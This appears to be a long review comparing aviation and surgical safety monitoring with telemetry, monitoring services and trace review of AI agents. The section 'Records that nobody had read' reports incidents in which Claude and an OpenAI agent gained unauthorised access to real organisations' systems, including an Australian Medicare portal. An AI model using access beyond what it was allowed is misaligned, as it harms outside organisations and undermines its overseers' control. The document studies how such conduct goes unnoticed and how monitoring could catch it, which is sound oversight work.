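IranAir compared recorder analysis, line checks and LOSA only in theory. *Drawing the Line* (Darby, 2012) reports that Khoshkhoo and his co-authors raised the usual objections that recorders miss crew behaviour and that pilots perform for the examiner on line checks. They also thought that recorder analysis cost too much for what it achieved, and that LOSA avoided these weaknesses and complemented the other methods. They did not report using all three on the same flights, which would have shown what each one missed.

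IranAir's first audit, in 2009, lasted three months. Observers recorded at least one threat on 73% of flights and at least one crew error on 94%, with as many as 20 errors on a single flight. About two thirds of the threats came from the airline itself, most often from aircraft malfunctions or flying with equipment out of service. The airline then changed some of its procedures, its training and its policy on stabilised approaches. A second audit found improvement in every category of error.

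These results are weak evidence about unstable approaches. IranAir guaranteed only ten observations per fleet, far below the 50 that LOSA programmes usually aim for. If 4% of approaches were unstable, observers on ten flights would have a 66% chance of seeing none. It is also slightly suspicious that every category improved, since one would expect the biggest gains where the airline had made changes. The training may have helped in every category, but the second group of observers may also have been more lenient, or the crews more used to being watched. Recorder analysis, which the authors thought poor value, would have been the better way to check whether the new approach policy had worked.

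### What each source contributed to the decisions

Airlines made the most progress when several kinds of evidence pointed to the same cause. Gunther described how airlines pooled flight data and pilots' voluntary reports, and found several airports where air traffic control or local conditions tended to leave crews too high or too fast. At Orlando, controllers worked with Delta and Continental to design a new visual approach that crews could fly using the aircraft's flight computer. The Presage survey later supported these findings, with 35–44% of pilots who had continued an unstable approach mentioning a late clearance or poor directions from controllers. Pilots could explain why unstable approaches were concentrated at the airports identified in flight data.

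The proposal to lower the compulsory go-around height to 300 feet was based on narrower evidence. The counts showed that crews ignored the existing rule, but not whether the rule or the crews were at fault. The argument that the rule was too strict came from the survey and the threshold experiment, as did the evidence that crews needed to communicate better. LOSA contributed little beyond helping to establish the rates, although only its observers had watched these decisions without having to make them.

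An airline could test the proposal by introducing the 300-foot rule on some fleets before others. Its flight data would show whether crews went around more often when the rule required it, and whether aircraft that continued past 500 feet while unstable touched down too fast or too far along the runway. Observers could check whether monitoring pilots made the new calls and record how the flying pilots responded.

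## Recordings searched by algorithms or coded by trained raters

Software can count unstable approaches because airlines have already defined them. For problems that nobody has defined, airlines have mostly had to rely on observers and pilots' reports. Since about 2000, researchers have tried to learn more from recordings. In aviation, they have written algorithms that search flight data without relying on preset limits. In surgery, trained raters watch recordings of operations and code them much as a LOSA observer codes a flight.

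### How an algorithm finds unusual flights

One of the best-documented methods is ClusterAD, which Lishuai Li developed at MIT with John Hansman. It assumes that airline flying is so standardised that most flights follow one of a few patterns. Li (2013), in *Anomaly Detection in Airline Routine Operations Using Flight Data Recorder Data*, described how it works:

1. **Turn each flight into a vector.** The software takes the same stretch of every flight, such as the last six nautical miles before touchdown. It reads each parameter at fixed distances from the runway and joins the readings into one long list. With *m* parameters and *n* distances, each flight becomes a single point in a space of *m* × *n* dimensions.
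2. **Reduce the dimensions.** A hundred parameters read at 100 points give 10,000 dimensions, but a large airline has only about 1,000 flights a day, so the points are too sparse to form groups. Many parameters also rise and fall together, such as fan speed and fuel flow. A standard technique, principal component analysis, replaces them with fewer combined variables. Li kept enough of these to preserve 90% of the variation, which in a trial on 365 Boeing 777 flights cut the landing data from 6,279 dimensions to 95.
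3. **Group similar flights.** A clustering algorithm called DBSCAN looks for places where at least a minimum number of flights lie within a set distance of each other. It extends each cluster for as long as neighbouring flights meet the same condition. Nobody has to tell it how many clusters to expect.
4. **Flag the outliers.** These are the flights that belong to no cluster.

Li adjusted the distance in the third step until the method flagged a chosen share of flights, such as 1%, so the analyst decides how many outliers there will be. If an airline did this every month, a well-flown month would produce as many outliers as a bad one. The number of outliers therefore can't be used to measure safety.

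Representing the whole approach as one vector works well for detecting problems that last, such as a speed that stays too high for several miles. A brief spike changes only a few of the vector's several thousand numbers, so it is easy to miss. Li therefore wrote a second version that treats each moment of a flight as its own vector and flags flights with many unusual moments.

### How the algorithms compare with preset limits

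In *Comparison of Algorithms for Anomaly Detection in Flight Recorder Data*, Das, Li and colleagues (2012) tested the first version of ClusterAD on 25,519 approaches to one European airport. They also tested MKAD, a NASA algorithm that uses the order in which switches and autopilot modes change. The airline's ordinary software had found Level 3 exceedances, the most severe level, on 729 of these flights.

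| Set to flag about 10% of flights | Flights flagged | Level 3 flights among them | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClusterAD | 2,539 | 220 (30%) | 73 |
| MKAD | 2,483 | 86 (12%) | 71 |

ClusterAD found three times as many of the severe cases as a random selection would have, while MKAD did only slightly better than chance. Li's second version later found about 70% of the severe cases at the same setting.

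These percentages are a poor measure of success, however, because an algorithm that reproduced the airline's list perfectly would add nothing to it. To be useful, an algorithm must also flag dangerous flights that the rules missed. Nobody has a complete list of dangerous flights to check against, so Das and colleagues reviewed examples with experts.

On one flight that both algorithms flagged, the crew started slowly, added too much power and ended well above their target speed. The expert thought they should ideally have gone around, but the airline's software had recorded only five minor exceedances. On another flight, which MKAD flagged but the other algorithm did not, the crew landed automatically in fog, with visibility of a tenth of a mile, using one autopilot. Procedures required two, so that the landing could continue if one failed. The airline's rules had also flagged this flight,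 but for its speed at touchdown and its flap setting.

Both algorithms also missed a landing that the airline's software found, in which the nose had come up so quickly that the tail might have struck the runway. They missed it because the rate at which the nose rises was not among the parameters they had received. An algorithm may not need preset limits, but someone still has to choose which parameters it receives.

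The same problem affected an earlier NASA tool, the Morning Report. Its developers at PNNL (2005), an American government laboratory, explained that it ran overnight and showed analysts the most unusual of the new flights. In *Comparative Analyses of Operational Flights with AirFASE and The Morning Report Tools*, Maille and Statler (2009) tested it on 79 easyJet flights, using 210 earlier flights on the same route as a baseline. The airline's own software found 19 severe events, and the Morning Report missed 16 of them. Seven of the missed events were for taxiing too fast, and the researchers had left out taxiing. Eight more depended mainly on parameters they had not included.

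The remaining miss points to a deeper weakness. Das and colleagues write that "if enough pilots make the same mistake it will no longer be atypical." One aircraft descended much too fast on its approach, but the Morning Report gave that phase an atypicality score of zero, possibly because 172 of the 289 flights had at least a mild version of the same problem.

The Bedford crew almost never made a complete control check, so an algorithm that compared the business jet only with its own history would have flagged the two flights with a complete check as unusual. Adding other operators' flights to the baseline would have helped identify the incomplete checks, provided that most of those operators' crews made complete ones.

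Slow changes are also hard to catch. *An incremental clustering method for anomaly detection in flight data* warns that without retraining, a model may produce more false alarms or miss more anomalies as flying patterns change. But if analysts keep updating the baseline with recent flights, a gradual decline in standards can become part of the baseline and go unflagged. A fixed limit would at least show the decline as a rise in exceedances.

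### What experts made of the outliers

Two versions of ClusterAD, each set to flag the most unusual 0.5% of 10,528 Airbus A320 flights, together flagged 88. Li chose 16 of these to represent the different patterns in the data and asked four airline pilots to judge them. The first four cases in the table come from that review, and the last comes from Maille and Statler.

| What the data showed | Expert judgement |
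|---|---|
| High speed, late flaps and engines at idle until just before landing | All four pilots thought it dangerous |
| Unusually high air pressure on a cold day | All four thought the flight normal |
| Unusual changes of engine power in a strong wind | All four thought it normal, and one praised the technique for saving fuel and reducing noise |
| Engines at idle until two miles out, then a late increase in power | Two thought it normal and two abnormal |
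| Falling acceleration on take-off, then full power | A quick and appropriate reaction, possibly to wind shear |

The algorithms identified all five only as outliers. A flight's distance from the nearest cluster shows how unusual it was, but an exceptionally skilful flight and an exceptionally poor one can be equally far away. The person reading the data has to decide whether the flight was skilful or poor.

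The pilots often disagreed about whether a flight was abnormal. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, their agreement was 0.38 for flights that both versions had flagged, 0.27 for those that only the first had flagged, and 0.04 for those that only the second had flagged. Li cautioned that the graphics may have caused some of the disagreement, because each pilot saw a given flight in a different format. With only 16 flights and four pilots, the exact figures matter little, but they give no reason to think that one expert's verdict on an outlier is enough.

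Some disagreements arose because the recording left out something anyone in the cockpit would have known. One pilot said that a flight with its engines at idle until 2.5 miles from the runway would count as unstable if the crew were flying in cloud. The recording didn't show whether they were, but an observer in the cockpit could have seen. For the disputed flight in the table, one of the pilots suggested telephoning the crew, as British Airways already did for its flagged events.

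Das and colleagues reached a similar limit with a crew who changed runways late in their approach. The pilot briefly selected an autopilot mode that would have made the aircraft climb, then corrected it. The recording showed the researchers the mistake and the recovery, which they could not have learned from the flight path alone, but they had no hypothesis about why the pilot had selected that mode. An observer might also have heard what led to the error.

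Reviewing outliers would be manageable for an airline. If 0.5% of flights were flagged, an airline with 300,000 flights a year would have 125 a month to examine, compared with the 400 to 500 events that British Airways flagged. Whether that would be a better use of analysts' time depends on how many of the outliers matter, which can't be estimated from Li's 16 flights because they were not a random sample.

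### Language models as analysts

More recent systems use language models to write the explanations that experts would otherwise supply. *Can Large Language Models Explain Flight Safety Events?* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes FlightLLM, a system built to explain hard landings, defined as those with a vertical acceleration of at least 1.5 g. The study used the last 30 seconds of data from 704 A320 flights.

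Language models handle long series of numbers poorly, so FlightLLM first reduces the recording to a set of measures, such as the rate of descent over the last 20 feet, and describes them in words. A conventional classifier predicts whether the landing was hard. The language model receives this prediction together with similar examples of hard and normal landings, then produces its own classification and an explanation of the cause. Xu and colleagues reported competitive accuracy and "reasonable explanations".

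The model's explanations can sound reasonable and still be wrong, because it has data on how the pilot moved the controls but not on what the pilot saw or intended. It also receives the classifier's answer, so its explanation may only justify that answer. Researchers could check this by giving it false predictions and seeing whether its explanations changed to fit them. Comparing its explanations with the crews' own would be a harder test, and more useful to an airline.

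Language models seem better suited to pilots' written reports. *Applications of natural language processing in aviation safety* (Nanyonga, Joiner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies, more than half of which used NASA's database of voluntary reports. One statistical method put 44% of reports in the right category, and the language model BERT correctly answered about 70% of questions about reports. Both methods are several generations old, so these figures are weak evidence of what current models can do.

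Other researchers use the same reports to imagine accidents that have not happened. In *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026), Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues had language models combine factors such as weather, equipment faults and miscommunication into a scenario with a chosen outcome. They judged realism by how closely each scenario resembled a real report, which discourages implausible scenarios but favours those close to what pilots already report. They recommended that experts review the results and warned that the method does not predict how likely a scenario is.

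Even a model that reads these reports well cannot recover what pilots left out, such as shortcuts they now see as normal.

### NASA's search for resilient behaviour

Researchers built most of these tools to find problems, so skilful recoveries turn up only by accident. In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues looked for such behaviour deliberately by combining flight data with pilots' reports and interviews.

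Like ICAO, Holbrook and colleagues started from the industry's lack of data on how crews make flights succeed. They noted that analyses implicate human error in up to 80% of accidents, and that people have used this figure to argue for a smaller human role in aviation. The figure can't show whether that role should shrink, because it leaves out every flight on which a person prevented an accident. In a talk the same year, *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook added that the available data affect how people think about problems and solutions.

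Erik Hollnagel, whose ideas also influenced American Airlines' observers, divides resilient performance into responding, monitoring, anticipating and learning. Responses are the easiest of these to find in flight data, because crews usually move a control when they respond. In the possible wind shear case, the data showed both the falling acceleration and the crew applying full power.

Monitoring often does not appear in the recorded flight parameters, because a check that finds everything correct does not change how the aircraft flies. The data may show an action taken in anticipation but not the reason for it. A crew who slow down early because they expect a late runway change produce the same data as a crew who do so out of habit. Learning might appear as a gradual change over many flights, but the data could not show what the pilots had learned or from whom.

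Reports and interviews can supply the missing reasons, but only when pilots notice what they did and think it worth mentioning. Routine good practice is easy to overlook for the same reason as routine shortcuts. The group's later work relied more on verbal accounts than on recorded flight parameters. The proceedings of ISAP (2021), an aviation psychology symposium, include a paper by Mumaw, Billman and Holbrook on learning from line observations. Another paper in the same session looked for safety-producing behaviour in pilots' reports.

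### The operating-room recorder

Some hospitals now study sound and video of routine work, which airlines do not normally do. The OR Black Box, developed by the surgeon Teodor Grantcharov and his colleagues in Toronto, records sound, readings from the patient's monitors, and video from both the operating room and the camera inside the patient. Trained analysts code the recording afterwards.

Jung, Jüni and colleagues (2020), in *First-year Analysis of the Operating Room Black Box Study*, followed 132 consecutive patients who had planned keyhole operations at one teaching hospital. The analysts found a median of 20 errors, eight events (mishaps such as bleeding) and 138 auditory distractions per operation. Eighty-four operations (64%) had at least one cognitive distraction, which takes the team's attention away from the task.

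The analysts counted about seven times as many errors per operation as the roughly three per flight that LOSA observers recorded. An operation is manual work from start to finish, and the analysts could replay it to count small slips of technique that a live observer might miss, so the difference does not show that surgeons are more careless than pilots. Both counts also depend heavily on what the observers or analysts treat as an error.

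The study shows that raters can extract a great deal from an ordinary operation, but it does not show that recording made operations safer. It covered only one hospital and one broad type of surgery. Grantcharov, one of its authors, founded the company that sells the recorder, so this evidence has the same weakness as much of the evidence on LOSA.

Raters can also use the recordings to study what goes well. In *System Factors Affecting Patient Safety in the OR*, Adams-McGavin, Jung and colleagues (2021) coded both threats to safety and "resilience supports", which helped teams cope with those threats. A surgical recording captures a team's words and actions together, whereas Holbrook's group had to combine separate sources to study such behaviour.

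### Live observation and coding afterwards

Coding an operating-room recording is closer to reading an AI agent's trace than any other method used in aviation or surgery. In both cases, the work is over and the reviewer has a record of what was said and done.

Coding a recording has advantages over observing live. A rater can pause when several things happen at once, and researchers can return to old recordings with new questions. Several raters can code the same operation independently, which tests whether they notice the same things. American Airlines' exercise with written accounts could not test this. Researchers can also stop a recording before the outcome so that raters judge a decision without hindsight, whereas a LOSA observer completes the form knowing that the flight landed safely.

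An observer who hears a change in a pilot's voice can lean over to see what the pilot is looking at, but a rater has only the views the cameras captured. If two people speak at once or someone blocks a camera, the information may be permanently lost. A rater may also miss what happened before the recording began, such as a conversation in the corridor that explains why two colleagues are barely speaking.

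Neither method directly shows what people were thinking. LOSA observers do not ask crews to explain their errors, though they can learn a good deal from ordinary conversation. Hospitals could recover some of this information by showing staff the recording and asking about particular moments, but staff might misremember or rationalise, as in any other debriefing.

It is also uncertain which method disturbs people less. A camera takes up less room than an observer, and staff may forget about it after a few weeks. But it keeps a permanent record of their voices and actions, while a LOSA observer leaves with only an anonymous account. A hospital could measure what each method misses by placing an observer in a room that is already being recorded and having the observer and the raters code the operation separately. For each finding that only the observer made, the recording would show whether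 the raters overlooked it or the recorder never captured it.

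## Telemetry from AI work: what can be counted and what is missing

Developers can store a trace of every AI agent run and compute figures from millions of them, such as how long agents work unaided and how often people stop them. They call these figures telemetry. Airlines count events in flight data for much the same purpose, but an agent's trace is very different from the data on a quick access recorder.

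### How a trace compares with flight data

| | Quick access recorder | Trace of an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it stores | Sensor readings at fixed intervals | Each message, tool call and result, with its time |
| Completeness | About 2,000 of 60,000 available parameters on a Boeing 777 | Potentially everything the agent read and wrote, but not what happened beyond its tools |
| Units | Knots, feet, degrees, g | Seconds and numbers of tool calls; none for most of the text |
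| Known safe limits | Many, set by manufacturers and airlines | A few permissions, such as a ban on internet access |
| Context | Little about clearances, visibility or workload | The task and the conversation so far, but not what the user left unsaid |
| Words | None | Yes, often including the model's reasoning |

A trace records words as well as actions, so it resembles flight data combined with a cockpit voice recording. An analyst can compare what the agent did with what the user requested, whereas flight data alone do not show whether a controller asked for a steep descent. Many traces also include the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought), which can explain a puzzling action but may not accurately describe why the model acted.

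Airlines know far more about what counts as unsafe than people who run AI agents do. An aircraft manufacturer gives a maximum speed for each flap setting, and the airline can write a rule to flag flights that exceed it. Nobody has agreed how many tool calls an agent should make, or how long it should work before a person looks at the results. An agent that makes 400 tool calls may be doing a large job carefully or repeating the same mistake. Permissions are the main exception. If an agent is not supposed to reach the internet, software can flag any connection it makes, just as an airline's software flags a bank angle beyond 35 degrees.

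Developers cannot easily work out other limits from experience, because models and tasks change within months. An airline that compares this year's landings with last year's, by contrast, is usually comparing the same types of aircraft. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure how three models released between September 2025 and February 2026 affected programmers' output at one company, but could not separate the models' effect from the programmers' growing use of AI. In one test, a made-up release in August 2025 appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

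### What privacy protection removes

People's conversations with AI systems are often private, which limits what a developer's staff can read. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to address this limit with the system described in *Clio* (2024). According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a later study of the system's privacy protections, a language model first writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out personal details. Software then groups similar descriptions and drops any group with too few conversations (the minimum might be 50) or too few users. Finally, a language model rates each remaining group's summary for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5.

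Clio can show what people commonly use Claude for, but it is a poor way to find rare problems. If 40 conversations in a million shared the same serious fault and formed their own group, a minimum group size of 50 would remove all of them. Airlines protect pilots by hiding the flight number and date, but their analysts can still examine each event.

OpenAI has used a method closer to event detection. Its language models search past conversations, from users whose settings allow it, for signs that the user's mood got worse. The models then assess whether ChatGPT did anything wrong that might explain the change, and software groups the results by theme. This can lead analysts to problems that nobody reported, but it will miss wrong answers that users are happy with.

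### How people supervise agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used privacy-preserving analysis to study whole sessions in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. It also studied a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built, but Anthropic could not link these calls into sessions. An airline would have a similar problem if it had a million recorder readings but did not know which came from the same flight.

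Anthropic measured how long turns lasted in Claude Code. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, then fell somewhat. These figures do not show whether Claude used the time well. A longer turn could mean that users trusted the agent more, gave it harder work or failed to notice that it was stuck. In a sample of interruptions, users stopped Claude in 17% of cases because it was slow, hanging or doing too much.

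Claude Code asks the user to approve each action unless the user changes the setting. Newer users used automatic approval for all actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interpreted this to mean that people stop checking each action as they gain experience and instead intervene when something goes wrong.

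That is plausible, but the counts also fit other explanations. Anthropic itself noted that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. The comparison also covered only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out in February must have averaged about five a day, and such heavy users probably differed from most newcomers from the start. An interruption at least shows that someone was paying attention. When a turn runs without one, the user may have been watching and satisfied, or may have been away.

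Anthropic estimated that 73% of tool calls by its customers' agents had some human involvement and that only 0.8% were irreversible. Claude made these judgements, and privacy rules prevented staff from inspecting the underlying data by hand. At British Airways, a pilot assessed every flagged event. Anthropic validated Claude's classifications and found that Claude often overestimated human involvement, so it treated the human involvement figures as upper bounds.

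The estimate for irreversible actions is so low that a small rate of labelling errors could distort it. If Claude wrongly labelled one in 200 reversible calls as irreversible, those mistakes would make up about 60% of the calls counted as irreversible. Even with correct labels, Anthropic could not tell some things, such as whether a customer's agent had traded cryptocurrency for real or only in a test.

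Anthropic has since analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, partly to learn whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex work. The data average fewer than two sessions per person, so they are enough to compare large groups but not to follow how most individuals change with practice.

### One company's doubled output

A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues can review before someone merges it. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. He and colleagues followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026, using records of 196,212 pull requests.

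Output rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a ratio of 2.09. Some of that increase might have happened without AI. The main estimate of the gain from AI is 1.46 times, which comes from comparing the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same over those months. Even this estimate is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. Developers do not seem to have produced more pull requests by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

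| Share of pull requests | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests that reverted (undid) earlier changes declined slightly. They called the merge rate essentially flat, but it fell from 91% to 85%, so the share left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%. If these rates apply to the same months as the output figures, each developer went from about two unmerged pull requests a month to between six and seven. Some of these may have been low-effort experiments that were worth trying and dropping, but they can't be identified from the count alone.

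The company's volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. Together with the review figures, this implies that people reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, while the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The pool of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier size, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer.

These counts show that output rose greatly and that human review did not keep pace. They are decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but He and colleagues acknowledged that merges, reverts and quick fixes do not capture defects, incidents or how hard the code will be to maintain. The merge rate is an especially weak measure of quality when the people deciding what to merge have less time for each decision. An approval without comment is as ambiguous as a monitoring pilot's silence during an approach,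 because the reviewer may have read every line and found nothing wrong or may not have read the code at all.

How long a pull request takes to merge is just as hard to interpret. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster than people's on average, perhaps because they were more limited in scope. At He's company, AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging, after adjustment for size, author and month. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests people made with AI closed without explicit review. A fast merge may therefore mean that the change was simple or that nobody looked at it closely.

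Measures of review can also show different trends. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no traceable AI use throughout the period from early 2024 to June 2026. But by the end of that period, the number of review comments per thousand lines on these pull requests had fallen to 46% of its early 2024 level. For pull requests with traceable AI use, the figure was 36%. An organisation that tracked only whether a review took place would have missed most of this decline.

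The comment counts are not enough to identify the cause. The extra volume may have overloaded reviewers, and the researchers may have counted some undetected AI code as human-written. Comments per line would also fall if people submitted longer changes and reviewers wrote the same number of comments on each.

### Records that nobody had read

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems weeks or months earlier. The developers already had the records they needed to discover this.

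Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By 24 July, staff had found three incidents involving six runs, the earliest from April. The test environments should have been sealed off, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and Claude had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations, which had not noticed.

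In five of the six runs, Claude eventually recognised that the target was real. Anyone reading those traces at the time would probably have realised that something was wrong. Anthropic acknowledged that it and the outside company that ran the tests could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped to find the problem sooner. User privacy did not prevent such a review, because these were Anthropic's own tests.

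Reading a small sample would probably have missed the six runs. Six in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so someone who read 300 runs at random would have had a 1.3% chance of opening one of them. A rule that flagged any internet connection would have been much more likely to find them, since the limit was clear and applied to every run. As with the missed control checks before the Bedford crash, the evidence had been recorded but nobody had searched for it.

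OpenAI was slower. On 18 June, US time, one of its agents gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching medical spending for an internal test. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on documents released to the Australian parliament in November, reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of runs. The company emailed the agency responsible, Services Australia, on 10 September.

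Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that 84 days passed between the incident and OpenAI's email to the agency. OpenAI took up to 55 days to find and document the incident, then at least 29 more to tell anyone outside the company. Routine analysis could have removed much of the first delay, but it could not have shortened the second. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay after discovery to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had learned it was better to inform people even with partial information.

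The Australian government had not noticed the breach either. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. After the warning, Services Australia staff searched the agency's logs to check OpenAI's account of the breach, so the agency apparently had a record too. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

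The Hugging Face case also had an earlier warning. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI found the behaviour behind the case had emerged in the company's research environment more than two months before.

Searching a large backlog of records is expensive. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models search roughly 50 petabytes of data. The Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that the company expected the work to take months and had already informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. An airline that analyses each day's recordings overnight avoids such a backlog.

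OpenAI also set up a process for reporting incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) covered its first disclosures on 16 September. The Medicare breach was not among them, although OpenAI had known about it for at least a month. Tom's Hardware explained that cases affecting a third party go on a "Slow Track". There may be good security reasons for this, but outsiders therefore cannot use the published cases to estimate how often such incidents occur.

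### Proposals for an AI flight recorder

Researchers have proposed flight recorders for AI for several years, usually with crash recorders in mind. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) recommended building a "black box" into AI systems so that investigators could learn how an accident or near miss happened. *Towards Responsible Generative AI* (2023) extended the idea to agents. Its recorder would store the inputs and outputs of every component, including the model and its tools, possibly in a log that nobody could alter. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), which cites the US rule on flight data and cockpit voice recorders, considered activity logs alongside real-time monitoring and agent identifiers.

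*NovaFabric* (2026) describes software that turns "every important agent run" into a sealed record that people can inspect, replay and compare with other runs. This would help an auditor check exactly what an agent did and whether anyone has changed the record since. But someone has to decide which runs are important. Anthropic's six runs were part of its routine testing, and nobody treated them as important until July.

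Better records would probably have made little difference to the late discoveries at Anthropic and OpenAI, because both companies' existing records were good enough to establish what had happened once someone looked. The companies lacked a routine for searching all their records and a person to examine what the search found. British Airways had both for its flight recorder data, and its routine covered every flight.

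OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service that comes closer to that routine. The service reviews an agent's reasoning and actions in consequential situations, such as handling sensitive data or making destructive changes, and it can stop the conversation. A flag means only that the agent's actions need review, much like an exceedance that a pilot has not yet assessed. OpenAI warns that the monitoring can miss problems and flag legitimate activity.

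A developer could also copy British Airways' practice of keeping a few values from every ordinary flight. For example, it might record how often each agent tried to get past a block, so that analysts would know what was normal for a given model and task before they set a limit. They would have to do this again for each new model. To find out how often the monitoring was wrong, people would need to read some flagged runs and some unflagged ones.

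## Watching AI work: observed sessions and close reading of traces

Telemetry can show that a developer merged twice as many changes, or that an agent ran for 40 minutes without interruption. Someone has to watch the work or read the trace to learn what happened in that time. Researchers have recorded programmers' screens, sat in on their sessions and read the reasoning that agents wrote as they worked.

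### A trial with screen recordings

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), the best-known of these studies, was designed to measure speed. The researchers, from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, asked 16 programmers to list real tasks in software projects they already worked on. For each task, a simulated coin flip determined whether the programmer could use AI. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because the programmers defined the tasks before the coin flip, they could not appear more productive by splitting their work into smaller pieces, as they could if the study had counted pull requests.

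Across 246 tasks, programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had predicted that it would save them 24% of their time, and after the study they still thought it had saved them 20%. They were wrong about whether they had gone faster, whereas pilots' reports can be wrong about why something happened. The programmers also reported the measured times themselves, but they logged them task by task, which is probably more reliable than a general impression at the end.

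The programmers usually also recorded their screens. People with programming experience labelled 128 of the recordings for METR, covering 143 hours of video, or 29% of all the hours worked. They marked each activity to within about ten seconds, using 27 categories such as reading code, running tests and waiting for the AI. If they could not tell what someone was doing, they wrote "unknown". METR checked one submission in ten and paid a bonus for accurate timing. It then discarded recordings that were badly broken, showed cheating or differed in length by more than 20% from the time the programmer reported. This left 74 recordings, totalling 84 hours.

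These recordings showed that with AI, programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They were also idle slightly more often. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took 9% of their time, and waiting took 4%. If a task took 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, reviewing and cleanup would take about 11 minutes and waiting about five, so neither alone would account for the extra 19.

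Becker and colleagues could not tell from the recordings why the AI helped so little, so they turned to interviews, programmers' notes and comparisons between groups of tasks. They found evidence for five of the 21 possible causes they examined, including the AI's unreliability and the programmers' deep knowledge of their own projects, but they called this evidence speculative. The labelled recordings may also have been unrepresentative, because METR labelled shorter ones first and programmers often did not record small changes.

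METR's labels describe what a programmer was doing, whereas a LOSA observer also records what went wrong and who noticed. METR's labels for accepted and rejected suggestions come closest to this, but they combine a decision with its outcome. The labeller had to mark a suggestion as rejected both when the programmer turned it down at once and when the programmer accepted it but later undid the change because the code was broken. LOSA has separate entries for response and outcome, which preserve the difference between catching a mistake immediately and catching it later.

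### What later measurements show

The 19% slowdown comes from a trial of early-2025 tools and should not be used as an estimate for current ones. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) points out that the agent in that trial had limited abilities and that programmers worked with it interactively instead of leaving it to work alone.

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. It published the results in February (METR, 2026).

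| Programmers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the figures alone do not establish that AI saved time. METR thought the figures probably understated AI's benefit, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One programmer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part.

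Programmers also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they often worked on something else while an agent was running. An airline crew flies one aircraft at a time, so everything an observer sees in the cockpit belongs to one flight. Someone watching a programmer with three agents running would have to decide which task each minute belonged to.

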